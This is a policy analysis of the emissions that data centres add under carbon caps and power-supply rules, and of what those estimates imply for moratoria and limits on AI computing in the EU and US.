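The EU Emissions Trading System limits emissions from power plants, heavy industry, shipping and some flights, which together produce about 40% of the EU total. Companies need one allowance for each tonne they emit (Dwyer, 2026, *What the EU’s carbon market review means for climate action*). They buy about 57% of the allowances at auction and get the rest free.

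Suppose gas plants that emit 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour supply a steady 100 MW data centre. They emit an extra 350,400 tonnes a year and need that many more allowances. At €79.11 each, the price S&P Global reported for 17 July 2026, the allowances would cost about €28 million. The cap hasn't changed, so the allowance price rises until other companies cut their emissions by the same amount. The cuts might come from a steelworks in Spain or a coal plant in Poland.

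Economists call this the waterbed effect. Perino, Ritz and van Benthem (2019), in *Overlapping Climate Policies*, measure it as the share W of a change in emissions that the carbon market cancels out. They apply it to policies that cut emissions, but the arithmetic is the same for a small increase:

net added emissions = emissions added at an unchanged allowance price × (1 − W)

With a fixed cap, W is 1 and the net effect is zero. With a carbon tax, W is 0 and the data centre adds the full 350,400 tonnes. Neither the average nor the short-run marginal emission rate shows this difference, because both describe power plants, not the allowance market.

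### The EU's reserve weakens the offset

The EU cap isn't fixed, because of the Market Stability Reserve. Each year, the European Commission calculates the surplus, which is the number of allowances that companies hold but haven't used. If the surplus is large, the Commission puts some allowances in the reserve instead of auctioning them. It cancels any allowances in the reserve above a threshold, which has been 400 million.

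A data centre's extra emissions use up part of the surplus of emissions allowances. The European Commission then holds back fewer allowances and may cancel fewer, so total emissions can rise. Under the rules in its *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026), the size of this effect depends on the surplus.

| Surplus (million allowances) | Moved into the reserve over 12 months | Effect of one extra tonne emitted |
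|---|---|---|
| Above 1,096 | 24% of the surplus | 0.24 fewer moved in the first year |
| 833 to 1,096 | The surplus minus 833 million | 1 fewer moved |
| 400 to 833 | None | No change |
| Below 400 | None, and 100 million released | No change |

Carbon Pulse's *EU’s Market Stability Reserve to withdraw another 190.5 mln allowances from ETS* (2026) reports that the surplus of allowances was 1,023 million at the end of 2025, below the upper threshold for the first time. The Commission will therefore hold back 190 million allowances between September 2026 and August 2027. If power plants had emitted another million tonnes in 2025, it would hold back 189 million. Perino and colleagues note that the system works like a carbon tax in this range.

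The main estimates assumed a weaker reserve that took in 12% of the surplus each year from 2023 until the surplus fell below 833 million allowances in 2030. W, the share of unused allowances that stays in the market, was therefore 0.88⁵ = 0.53 for allowances left unused in 2025. The estimates of W were 0.21 for 2020 and 1 for 2030.

Once the surplus falls below 833 million, the offset is complete again. If that happened two years after the 100 MW data centre opened, its first two years would add about 0.7 million tonnes to total emissions. Other companies would have to offset the remaining 4.6 million tonnes from its 15-year life.

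Expectations can even reverse the effect. In Perino and colleagues' model, a cut in emissions that companies expect many years ahead can raise total emissions, because they save fewer allowances in the meantime and the reserve cancels fewer. By the same logic, news of a large data centre opening in 2032 could slightly lower total emissions, because companies would save more allowances, expecting higher prices, and the reserve would cancel some of them.

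In October 2026, EU negotiators agreed to raise the cancellation threshold from 400 million to 700 million allowances (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool*, 2026). The European Parliament approved the deal on 24 November, but it still needed the member states' formal approval (Votemap, *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*).

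On the Commission's figures, the reserve should grow from 400 million allowances at the start of 2026 to about 647 million by the end of the year and 774 million by August 2027. Under the new threshold of 700 million, the Commission would cancel none of the 647 million, but it could cancel any excess a year later. While the reserve is above the threshold, each allowance that the data centre keeps out of it leaves one fewer to cancel. Below the threshold, that allowance would have stayed in the reserve for later release, so extra emissions now mean fewer allowances later. The higher threshold therefore increases the total supply of allowances but makes it more likely that later reductions will fully offset the data centre's extra emissions.

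### Lawmakers can loosen the cap

In July 2026, the Commission proposed slowing the fall in the cap to 3.7% a year from 2031 and 1.7% from 2036. Under current law, the cap falls by 4.4% a year from 2028 and reaches zero around 2039. The 1.7% rate assumes that the EU can count emission cuts it pays for abroad, and HSF Kramer (2026) reports that it would be 2.7% if good-quality credits for those cuts weren't available. European Parliament's *EU Emissions Trading System and market stability reserve* (2026) puts the planned purchase at 260 million credits. The Commission would also add an allowance for each tonne of CO2 that it pays companies to remove permanently from the air.

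Dwyer quotes estimates of 2 billion to 2.4 billion extra tonnes from the whole proposal. Gas plants supplying 57 GW of data centres would take ten years to emit 2 billion tonnes. The new removals and foreign credits would offset part of the increase only if they represent real cuts. Linklaters expects a political agreement by early 2027. Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) described the 2040 climate target as at risk.

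Governments such as Italy's and Poland's complained about the cost to heavy industry, and data centres are not the stated reason for these changes. But data centres push up the allowance price, which adds to the pressure for a looser cap. If lawmakers issued one more allowance for each tonne that data centres added, the offset would disappear. Perino and colleagues leave this political response out of their model, and it would be very hard to measure. A claim that European data centres add nothing to emissions therefore depends on lawmakers not loosening the cap in response to the higher prices that data centres help to cause.

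### US caps and the power they don't cover

The United States has no national cap on power-plant emissions. At the start of 2026, the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) capped CO2 from power plants in ten northeastern states: Connecticut, Delaware, Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts, New Hampshire, New Jersey, New York, Rhode Island and Vermont. Virginia, which has the most data centres of any state, left at the end of 2023. In November 2025, Pennsylvania dropped its plan to join. California and Washington have caps that cover most of their economies, and California shares its carbon market with Quebec.

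Price limits weaken the offset under these caps. RGGI has a minimum auction price, and when bids fell to that level from 2010 to 2012, the states retired the unsold allowances. A new data centre in those years would have led power companies to buy allowances that would otherwise have been retired. RGGI also sells a limited number of extra allowances when prices are high, as it did in 2014 and 2015. Its cap fully offsets extra emissions only when the price is above the minimum and below the level that triggers these extra sales.

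Perino and colleagues cite a 2017 estimate that California's allowance price had an 83% chance of being at one of the programme's fixed price levels by 2030. The expected offset is therefore 17%, so about 291,000 of the data centre's 350,400 tonnes would add to total emissions. California has changed its rules since 2017, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

Imported power can leave a larger gap in coverage. California requires importers to buy allowances and bans "resource shuffling", in which a supplier redirects its existing clean power to California and sends its coal power elsewhere. One study that Perino and colleagues cite found that, with these rules, emissions increases in neighbouring states would offset only 9% of California's cuts. Another found that a carbon price without a charge on imports would achieve 25% to 35% of the cuts from a price covering the whole region.

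RGGI doesn't charge for emissions from imported electricity. When it began, emissions outside the region rose by about half a tonne for each tonne that its members cut, according to a study by Fell and Maniloff that Perino and colleagues quote. This matters in Maryland, which belongs to RGGI but shares the PJM grid with Pennsylvania, Ohio and West Virginia.

Suppose a new 100 MW data centre in Maryland gets 40 MW from gas plants under the cap, which emit 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, and 60 MW from plants outside it, which emit 0.6. It adds 16 tonnes an hour inside the cap and 36 outside. Other plants under the cap then have to cut their emissions by 16 tonnes an hour, but if plants outside the cap emit 8 tonnes more as a result, the net saving is only 8. Total emissions rise by 44 tonnes an hour instead of 52, so the cap offsets about 15% of the increase.

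### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On 4 March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a commitment to "build, bring, or buy" the power for their data centres, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). TechInformed notes that the commitment is voluntary.

The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) has five parts. Companies will pay for new supply, for the grid upgrades they need, and for the power set aside for them, whether or not they use it. They will also hire and train local workers and, where possible, make backup generators available during shortages. The new supply must come from "new or otherwise additive power plants", but the pledge doesn't define "additive". The law firm Perkins Coie reads it as net-new capacity.

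That condition is closer to additionality than anything in the current Scope 2 rules. A company couldn't easily meet it by buying power from a reactor that would have run anyway, as Amazon did at Susquehanna. But the pledge sets no limit on emissions and doesn't require clean power, so a gas plant qualifies.

The pledge also doesn't specify how much a new plant has to run. A plant on the grid runs only when its power is cheap enough, regardless of who paid to build it. The next table shows the emissions that a data centre drawing a steady 100 MW would add under different ways of meeting the pledge, assuming that existing plants supply any remaining power and emit 0.5 tonnes per megawatt-hour.

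| New supply | How it runs | Net added emissions (t/year) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Existing plants supply everything | 438,000 |
| Simple-cycle turbine on the grid | 10% of the time | 444,000 |
| Simple-cycle turbine off the grid | All the time | 499,000 |
| Combined-cycle plant on the grid | All the time | 350,000 |
| Solar farm with the same yearly output, fully additional | By day | 88,000 |

The turbine that runs 10% of the time could help prevent shortages and would leave emissions almost unchanged. A pledge stated in terms of megawatt-hours and tonnes of emissions, as well as capacity, would distinguish between these cases.

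State and federal rules have a similar gap. *“Bring Your Own Power” Can’t Fix Data Centers’ Emissions Problem* (Ramanan, 2026) finds that few state proposals for data centres to supply their own power set clear emissions limits. It also describes orders from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission that deal with who pays rather than emissions. They require six regional grid operators to show they can connect data centres without placing an undue burden on other customers.

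### Tariffs and interruptible connections

A large-load tariff is a set of prices and contract terms for very large electricity users. In 2025, Ohio's regulator required new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Connection requests then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW.

Tariffs that remove speculative connection requests affect generation mainly through planning. A utility that plans for every request may build gas plants or postpone coal closures for data centres that are never built, and such a tariff could prevent that. It has much less effect on the emissions from a data centre that does get built, and it may weaken the company's incentive to cut demand, because the company has already committed to paying for most of its capacity.

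A tariff can also finance clean power. In Nevada, Google has agreed to pay for a planned 115 MW geothermal plant through a special tariff. The plant's output, like that of a new reactor, is more likely to be additional than the output of another solar farm.

Interruptible connections let the grid operator cut a user's supply when power is short. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, applies this to new users of 75 MW or more during grid emergencies. The direct effect on CO2 is small. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid put diesel at 1,714 pounds of CO2-equivalent per megawatt-hour, or 0.78 tonnes. If a 100 MW data centre ran on diesel generators for 50 hours a year, they would emit about 3,900 tonnes, while power plants at 0.5 tonnes would emit 2,500 less. The net increase of 1,400 tonnes is about 0.3% of what the data centre adds in a year. (Diesel exhaust is a bigger concern for people who live nearby.)

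Interruptible connections have more effect on power plant construction and on when the data centre connects. The grid needs fewer plants for peak hours, and the Duke University modelling found that this could avoid a substantial amount of new gas capacity. The data centre may also connect sooner, which saves about 61,000 tonnes a year if it would otherwise have run on its own simple-cycle turbines, but adds 438,000 tonnes for each year gained if it would otherwise have waited.

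### Ireland's connection policy and EU efficiency rules

Data centres used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, and the grid operator had almost stopped accepting new ones around Dublin. In December 2025, the Irish energy regulator set conditions for new connections. A new data centre must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches its requested capacity and takes part in the wholesale market. Within six years, it must also match at least 80% of its yearly electricity use with additional renewable power generated in Ireland.

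The on-site plant can burn gas. But because it takes part in the market, it can stay off when wind power is plentiful, unlike an off-grid plant.

The renewable condition has a greater effect on generation. If gas plants emitting 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour are always on the margin, a 100 MW data centre adds 350,400 tonnes a year, and fully additional wind power equal to 80% of its use avoids 280,300, leaving about 70,000. The real figure would be higher, because some of the wind power would be generated when the grid already had a surplus. A data centre that bought no renewable power until the six-year deadline would add 2.1 million tonnes before then.

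Irish power plants are under the EU cap, so the waterbed effect applies to avoided emissions as well as added ones. With a full offset, the renewable condition would lower Ireland's emissions and the allowance price, but not the EU total. It affects the total only in years when the reserve weakens the offset, or if lower prices make governments more willing to keep the cap tight.

EU-wide rules for data centres require much less. Under the 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy use, water use, waste heat reuse and share of renewable power each year. The renewable share can include certificates from existing power plants. Operators don't have to estimate the emissions their demand adds, and reporting alone doesn't change how much any power plant generates.

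Efficiency standards can reduce demand directly. The usual measure is the site's total electricity use divided by the amount its computers use. Germany's efficiency law, as passed in 2023, set a limit of 1.2 for data centres opening from July 2026. For 100 MW of computing, an improvement from 1.5 to 1.2 lowers demand from 150 MW to 120 MW and cuts emissions by about 105,000 tonnes a year at 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. But if the grid connection limits the site, the owner may use the spare 30 MW for more computers, and the site would then do 25% more computing for the same emissions as before the improvement.

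### The hydrogen tax credit as a precedent

The United States has already written rules for a hydrogen tax credit that require new, local and hourly-matched clean power. The credit, created by the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, offered up to $3 per kilogram of clean hydrogen. Making hydrogen by splitting water takes about 55 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilogram. If that electricity comes from gas plants that emit 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, each kilogram of hydrogen results in 22 kg of CO2, roughly twice as much as making it from natural gas. The limit for the full credit was 0.45 kg of CO2 per kilogram of hydrogen.

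Companies could meet that limit on paper with certificates from existing wind farms, so the Treasury had to decide which clean power would count. Ricks, Xu and Jenkins (2023) modelled the choices for the western United States in *Minimizing emissions from grid-based hydrogen production in the United States*. In their model, subsidised hydrogen could cause more emissions than hydrogen from fossil fuels if the conditions weren't strict. Requiring hourly matching with new clean plants on the same grid was the most effective option, and added less than $1 per kilogram to the cost, or about $18 per megawatt-hour. Even then, hydrogen producers competed with other buyers for a limited supply of clean power, which indirectly caused some emissions.

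The Treasury's final rules of January 2025 had three conditions:

- The clean plant must have started operating no more than three years before the hydrogen plant.
- Both plants must be in the same grid region.
- Matching is annual through 2029 and hourly from 2030.

The Treasury made exceptions for some reactors at risk of closing. It also accepted existing clean plants in California and Washington, because those states combine an emissions cap with clean power laws. In effect, it relied on the caps to offset the emissions from the extra demand, although California's price limits and the grid's links to other states make that offset incomplete.

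In July 2025, Congress shortened the hydrogen credit, so projects must now start construction before 2028 instead of 2033 to qualify. The matching rules remain in place, but they will probably apply to far fewer plants than the Treasury expected, so the hourly requirement may get little testing.

The hydrogen credit shows that officials can write such conditions in enough detail to apply them, but it is weaker evidence on whether data centre companies would accept them. The credit was worth about $55 per megawatt-hour of electricity used, so hydrogen producers had a strong reason to comply. A data centre gets no such payment, though faster access to the grid may be worth even more to its owner. Hydrogen producers can also stop production when clean power is scarce, whereas most data centres would need batteries or clean power plants that run at night.

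### Cost, delay and unequal treatment

Without conditions on data centres' power supply, other customers pay part of the cost that opponents of strict conditions object to. Rhodium Group estimates that faster data-centre growth would raise the total cost of the US power system by 13% to 15% in 2035. Household rates would rise by about 2%. Commercial rates would fall by about 3% because data centres would spread the costs over more sales. Rhodium thinks the Ratepayer Protection Pledge could reduce the effect on households if companies keep to it. Energy market experts quoted in *Trump and AI leaders tout his ‘build your own power plant’ pledge* (Colman, Miller and Long, 2026) doubt that it will protect households.

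An AI company can afford clean power, since even full hourly matching would take only about 2% of its revenue at the Princeton study's premium. Delay is a more serious problem, because new power plants usually take longer than data centres to approve and build. An owner who has to wait for clean supply may install gas turbines and stay off the grid, which would raise emissions. Regulators could prevent this by applying the same emissions conditions to on-site plants, though these often fall under different agencies. They could also phase the conditions in, as the Treasury and Ireland did, but three years without matching would add about 1.3 million tonnes of emissions for a 100 MW site at 0.5 tonnes per megawatt-hour.

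Marginal accounting supports the objection about unequal treatment, because it doesn't distinguish new users from old ones. Regulators can reply that a connection request is a good time to set conditions, because the owner can still change the design, the site or the power contract, while the owner of a steelworks built decades ago has fewer options.

That reply doesn't justify the same conditions for every new user. A steelworks that replaces a coal furnace with an electric one also adds electricity demand but stops burning coal. If the clean-power condition made the change too expensive, total emissions could rise. Rules that apply only above a certain size would exempt heat pumps and electric cars, but not a large electric furnace. Regulators would therefore need to count the fuel a new user stops burning as well as the electricity it starts to use.

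## What emissions estimates imply for limits on AI computing

Clean-power conditions apply to a data centre because it is a large new user of electricity, whatever its computers do. Other proposals would limit the computing itself. Compute governance means regulating AI through the chips, data centres and training runs it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) sets out the case for it, mainly as a way to prevent major harms from AI. Campaigns against new data centres often combine that aim with concerns about climate change.

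### Chips as a point of control

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives four reasons to regulate chips: large numbers of them are detectable, training advanced AI requires many, they are easy to count, and only a few companies control the supply chain. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) adds that companies that rent out chips could record their customers' use, check what customers are doing, and act against those who break the rules.

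Those records would also help estimate emissions, because chip-hours convert fairly easily to megawatt-hours. Converting megawatt-hours to tonnes of emissions is harder, and the right emission rate depends on what the estimate is for.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption and give the documents to the EU's AI Office on request. Reporting energy rather than tonnes of CO2 leaves the choice of emission rate open, but the documents aren't public.

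Setting a condition on building a data centre requires an estimate of the emissions it will add over its life, and therefore a long-run marginal rate. *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation that could impact existing facilities* (Burns, 2026) describes a proposal to make large data centres buy at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030. Suppose a data centre that draws a steady 100 MW would add 438,000 tonnes of emissions a year without the condition. If it bought a third of its electricity from fully additional solar power that avoids 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, it would still add about 321,000 tonnes a year.

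To judge a moratorium or a cap, a government needs to know how much blocking a data centre would reduce total emissions, which depends on what the owner does instead.

### From training operations to tonnes

Some AI rules apply above a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations used in training. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The energy for a run of that size is

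chip-hours = operations / (operations per second per chip × 3,600)

MWh = chip-hours × kilowatts per chip / 1,000

A chip like Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If it achieves 40% of that in practice and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 6.9 million chip-hours and 9,700 MWh. As a rough check, training Google's PaLM on older chips took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations and 3,500 MWh, which scales up to 14,000 MWh for 10²⁵ operations.

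| Power for a run of 10²⁵ operations | t/MWh | Tonnes of CO2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with frequent clean surpluses | 0.1 | 970 |
| Existing gas plants | 0.4 | 3,900 |
| Simple-cycle turbine on site | 0.57 | 5,500 |
| Existing coal plants | 1.0 | 9,700 |

Two runs exactly at the threshold could therefore differ tenfold in emissions. More efficient chips or lower-precision arithmetic would widen the range, since both reduce the energy per operation.

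The threshold also does not cover most of the electricity use. A data centre drawing a steady 100 MW uses 9,700 MWh in about four days. If it spent the whole year answering chatbot users, it would do no training, but at 0.5 tonnes per megawatt-hour it would add about 90 times as much CO2 as the 9,700 MWh training run. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists whether rules should cover inference as an open question. If a developer kept its runs below the threshold, it would probably use the same chips for other work, so emissions would hardly change.

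A cap on the number of chips in operation would track electricity use more closely, because chips draw power whatever they compute. It would still apply equally to chips in Oregon and West Virginia, even though the emissions from powering them can differ.

### Moratoria in 2026

The broadest US proposal is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres. Its definition covers any site used for AI at scale, and any site above 20 MW with liquid cooling or very power-dense servers. The pause would end only after Congress passed laws that require federal review of AI products before release, share the economic gains with workers, and ensure that new data centres don't raise electricity bills or worsen climate change.

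The bill is unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to AP's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). In July, Siegel and Portuondo (2026) reported in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* that a House committee was preparing other data-centre legislation without a moratorium. The Republican senator Josh Hawley also called for a moratorium after heavy Republican losses in the November elections, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

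States have gone further. Maine's legislature approved a moratorium in April, but the governor vetoed it. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused environmental permits for new hyperscale data centres for up to a year (Inside Climate News, *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale Data Centers*). The pause applies to proposed sites of at least 50 MW. Officials will use the time to work out how to measure a data centre's environmental effects (Randolph, 2026, *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*). A bill with stricter rules was on its way to Hochul in early December (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*).

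Texas, which has far more data centres, paused environmental permits for them in September (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). But two campaign groups found 35 permitting actions in the following weeks (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*), and regulators had resumed their reviews by mid-November (AP, 2026, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*).

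Most restrictions are local. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) counts temporary and permanent bans since 2023, the vast majority from 2026. Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cites a count of over 530 local laws by August, including restrictions short of a ban. Voters supported tighter controls on 46 of 47 local ballot measures in 2026, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). Boise banned "mega data centers" a week after the election, although it had no applications for any.

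These laws have stopped very little construction so far. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* describes a project-by-project audit by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Excluding the Texas pause, the audit found about 21 GW of planned data centres in areas with moratoria, but only 2.3 GW likely to be delayed. The other moratoria did not apply to the projects' sites, permits or timelines. SemiAnalysis expects 38 GW to open in 2027.

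Delaying the 2.3 GW by one year would avoid about 5 million tonnes of emissions, or less than half a percent of US power-sector emissions. This assumes that the capacity would have run at 50% on average, that each megawatt-hour would have emitted 0.5 tonnes, and that none of the computing moves elsewhere.

### The missing tonnes in the debate

Emissions estimates play a small part in the federal campaign for a moratorium on AI data centres. The findings in Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill quote technology executives on job losses and human extinction, but give no figure for CO2. Their closest figure is that a Louisiana data centre will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, presents the bill as a pause in AI development for "the safety of humanity". Sanders didn't mention climate when he first endorsed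 a moratorium, according to E&E News' *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*. The Rachel Carson Council's *Tell Congress to Pause Reckless AI Data Center Expansion*, an environmental group's appeal for the bill, mentions growing fossil fuel use but gives no tonnage.

Opponents of limits mostly don't dispute the emissions either. A plumbers' union objected to New York's pause because of lost jobs, and an economist quoted by Newsweek called a national moratorium "blunt and economically costly".

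The bill would require the energy secretary to publish each AI data centre's on-site and off-site greenhouse gas emissions every quarter, but it doesn't specify how to calculate the off-site emissions. If the department used average rates, Congress would learn little about the emissions the moratorium was preventing.

### Where refused computing goes

A large footprint doesn't by itself show that refusing a data centre would cut emissions by that amount. If the owner builds elsewhere, the saving is only the difference between the two sites, plus the emissions from any computing that never happens:

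tonnes avoided = D × (m₁ − r × m₂)

Here D is the electricity the refused site would have used in a year, m₁ and m₂ are the marginal rates at the refused and the replacement site, and r is the share of the computing that moves. The table uses WattTime's short-run rates for a 100 MW data centre at 95% of capacity, and 0.57 tonnes per megawatt-hour for an off-grid turbine.

| Refused site and replacement | Nothing moves (t/year) | Half moves (t/year) | Everything moves (t/year) |
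|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia, replaced in Texas | 463,000 | 270,000 | 77,000 |
| Northern Virginia, replaced by an off-grid site | 463,000 | 226,000 | −11,000 |
| Northern California, replaced in Northern Virginia | 309,000 | 78,000 | −154,000 |

A refusal in Northern California would cut emissions only if at least a third of the computing never happened.

The answer depends mainly on r, and there is no good estimate of it. If chips are the scarce input, companies will install them wherever they can get a building and power, and r will be close to 1. If sites and grid connections are scarcer, a refusal leaves some chips unbuilt or idle. Long connection queues suggest that sites matter, but local bans don't seem to have made sites much scarcer. *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026) finds that developers are increasingly choosing rural sites, where bans are less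 common. Kate Boicourt of the Environmental Defense Fund told Inside Climate News that town-by-town rules may only shift projects between towns.

emLab, a research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, is using records of individual data centres from 2010 to 2030 to separate the effect of changing locations from the effect of growing demand. That should help with m₁ and m₂, though not directly with r.

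The RGGI emissions cap, which covers New York's power plants, complicates the state's case. When the allowance price is between the programme's lower and upper limits, keeping a data centre out of New York mainly frees allowances for other plants. Suppose a data centre that would have added 350,400 tonnes a year from New York gas plants goes instead to an Ohio site where the marginal rate is 0.6 tonnes per MWh. Emissions under the cap stay roughly the same, while emissions in Ohio rise by about 526,000 tonnes a year. Even if only a tenth of the computing moved, total emissions could rise. New York also has little direct effect on the national total. Its market, combined with New Jersey's, had 657 MW in operation at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 MW in Virginia. The state's grid queue is much larger, with nearly 12 GW of proposed data-centre demand in May 2026, according to MeriTalk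 SLG's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year*, but developers rarely build everything in a queue.

A pause can also delay a data centre without cancelling it. A 100 MW site might run for 15 years on electricity whose emissions fall from 0.5 to 0.2 tonnes per megawatt-hour as new wind and solar farms open. Starting a year later replaces a year at 0.5 with an extra year at 0.2, which saves about 263,000 tonnes. The saving disappears if the wind and solar developers also wait a year because their customer is late.

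A national moratorium would leave developers fewer places to build, and Sanders's bill would also ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI use in any country without comparable laws. The export ban probably matters more for emissions than the construction ban, since without it the chips could go to a grid that relies on coal. It wouldn't affect chips made abroad without American involvement or chips already abroad. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats the number of chips that governments couldn't quickly locate as an unanswered question.

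### Damage per megawatt-hour

Instead of refusing a data centre, a government could charge it for the harm. The social cost of carbon is an estimate of the harm, in money, from one more tonne of CO2. The US government used $51 in 2021, and the EPA raised its estimate to about $190 in 2023. At the short-run marginal rate for Northern Virginia, the damage is

0.556 t/MWh × $51 ≈ $28 per MWh

0.556 t/MWh × $190 ≈ $106 per MWh

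*Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) gives Virginia's average commercial electricity price as $95 per megawatt-hour, so the higher damage estimate exceeds the price of the power.

AI chips cost much more than the electricity they use. Suppose each chip, with its share of the server and building, costs $40,000, lasts five years and draws 1.4 kilowatts around the clock.

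| Northern Virginia | $ per MWh |
|---|---|
| Carbon damage at $51 per tonne | 28 |
| Carbon damage at $190 per tonne | 106 |
| Electricity | 95 |
| Chips, servers and building | about 650 |
| Revenue, on Cleanview's estimate | 1,100–1,400 |

A charge of $106 would more than double the cost of electricity but add only about 14% to the total cost of running the chips, so most AI companies would pay it and keep operating. It would still affect where they build, because moving from Northern Virginia to Northern California would save $35 per megawatt-hour at WattTime's rates. It could also drive out users who earn less per megawatt-hour, such as cryptocurrency mines.

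A ban on AI computing is hard to justify by climate damage alone, because it would stop computing worth ten times its carbon damage along with computing worth less than the damage. This conclusion would change if the social cost of carbon were several times higher, or if AI companies' revenue greatly overstated the benefit to society, which is possible in a boom.

### Muller's $25 billion

Muller's paper estimates the damage from all US data centres, about 2,800 sites. Assuming they ran at 55% of capacity, they used roughly 251 TWh in 2025. Muller multiplied each site's electricity use by the emission rates of its grid region and valued the damage from CO2 at about $190 a tonne. For local air pollution, Muller used a model to estimate how much the power plants supplying the sites raised fine-particle levels in each county and how many early deaths followed, and valued each death at about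 $10 million.

The damage totals $24.6 billion a year, including $20.0 billion from greenhouse gases. The total falls to $9.9 billion with a carbon cost of $50 and rises to $33.6 billion if the sites run at 75% of capacity. Cryptocurrency mines cause about a quarter of the damage. Planned data centres would add $20.8 billion.

Muller uses average rates and assumes that data centres are part of the average load. The total therefore estimates the industry's share of the damage, not how much damage its demand adds.

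For the national total, the choice of rate matters less than the carbon price does. The paper doesn't report tonnes, but at exactly $190 each, $20.0 billion comes to 105 million tonnes, or 0.42 per megawatt-hour. A marginal rate of 0.5 would raise the carbon damage by about a fifth. (If Muller adjusted the $190 from 2020 to 2025 dollars, the implied rate is nearer 0.34 and the increase is almost half.)

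The choice between average and marginal emissions can change how states compare. Muller's carbon damage per megawatt-hour is $111 in Nebraska and $58 in Oregon, so moving a data centre from Nebraska to Oregon appears to nearly halve the damage. If similar gas plants supplied the extra power in both states, the move would not reduce the damage. If coal plants supplied it in Nebraska and gas plants in Oregon, the move would reduce the damage by more than Muller's figures suggest.

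Muller also compares the damage with the industry's contribution to GDP. Nationally, the damage is about 5% of the industry's GDP, but in North Dakota it is 5.5 times the industry's GDP there. This ratio is a weaker argument for a local ban than it looks, because a company can earn money in California from computing in North Dakota, and much of the value appears in other states' accounts. California has 37% of the industry's GDP and 2% of the damage.

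Muller assumes that AI uses 15% of data-centre electricity, which gives $3.7 billion in damage. If AI raises US GDP by 0.5%, the damage is 2.4% of the gain, and if it raises GDP by only 0.1%, about 12%. If AI uses 25% of the electricity, the top of EPRI's range, the damage is about 4% of the gain from a 0.5% rise in GDP.

The gains in this comparison are assumptions, and Muller calls the calculation provisional. The comparison also uses totals, whereas a decision to permit a data centre should depend on the added output and added damage from that site. AI as a whole could be worth far more than its pollution even if one more data centre, beside a coal plant that was about to close, would do more harm than good. Still, the comparison makes it hard to argue that today's emissions alone justify stopping AI.

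### Slowing AI through environmental rules

People who think AI is advancing dangerously fast have practical reasons to use environmental law anyway. Permitting systems already exist, and officials can refuse a permit without first agreeing on which models are dangerous. Data centres are also hard to hide. The politics are favourable, since nearly three quarters of Americans oppose data-centre construction in their area, according to a Gallup poll cited by Inside Climate News. And if a moratorium reduces total computing, it both cuts emissions and slows AI, so people can support it for either reason.

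A developer could meet an environmental condition by powering a data centre with a new reactor, which produces almost no emissions, and still train a dangerous model there. Someone who had argued for a limit only on climate grounds would then have no reason to oppose the training. Environmental limits can also restrict harmless computing. In New York, a cloud-storage site above the 50 MW threshold faces the same pause as a site for training frontier models, while existing data centres can keep training.

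Mixing the aims can also damage climate policy. Cancelling computing to cut CO2 costs more than $2,000 per tonne in lost revenue, far more than the clean-power purchases a regulator could require instead. If the pause pushes companies towards off-grid gas or states without a cap, it may not cut CO2 at all. Turner Lee and West, in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, want governments to hold the companies directly accountable. That would mean conditions stated in tonnes for emissions, and rules about models and training runs for safety.

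The safety case for a pause may still be sound. If a delay substantially reduced the chance of a catastrophe, the cost per tonne of CO2 wouldn't matter, and r would matter only because computing that moves to a country with weaker oversight could increase the danger. But supporters would have to defend that case with evidence about AI, which even an accurate carbon footprint can't provide.

Sanders's bill lists its climate and safety conditions separately, but the pause continues until Congress has met all of them. A data centre with no emissions, or one whose models had passed a federal safety review, would stay blocked while Congress argued about another condition, such as job losses.
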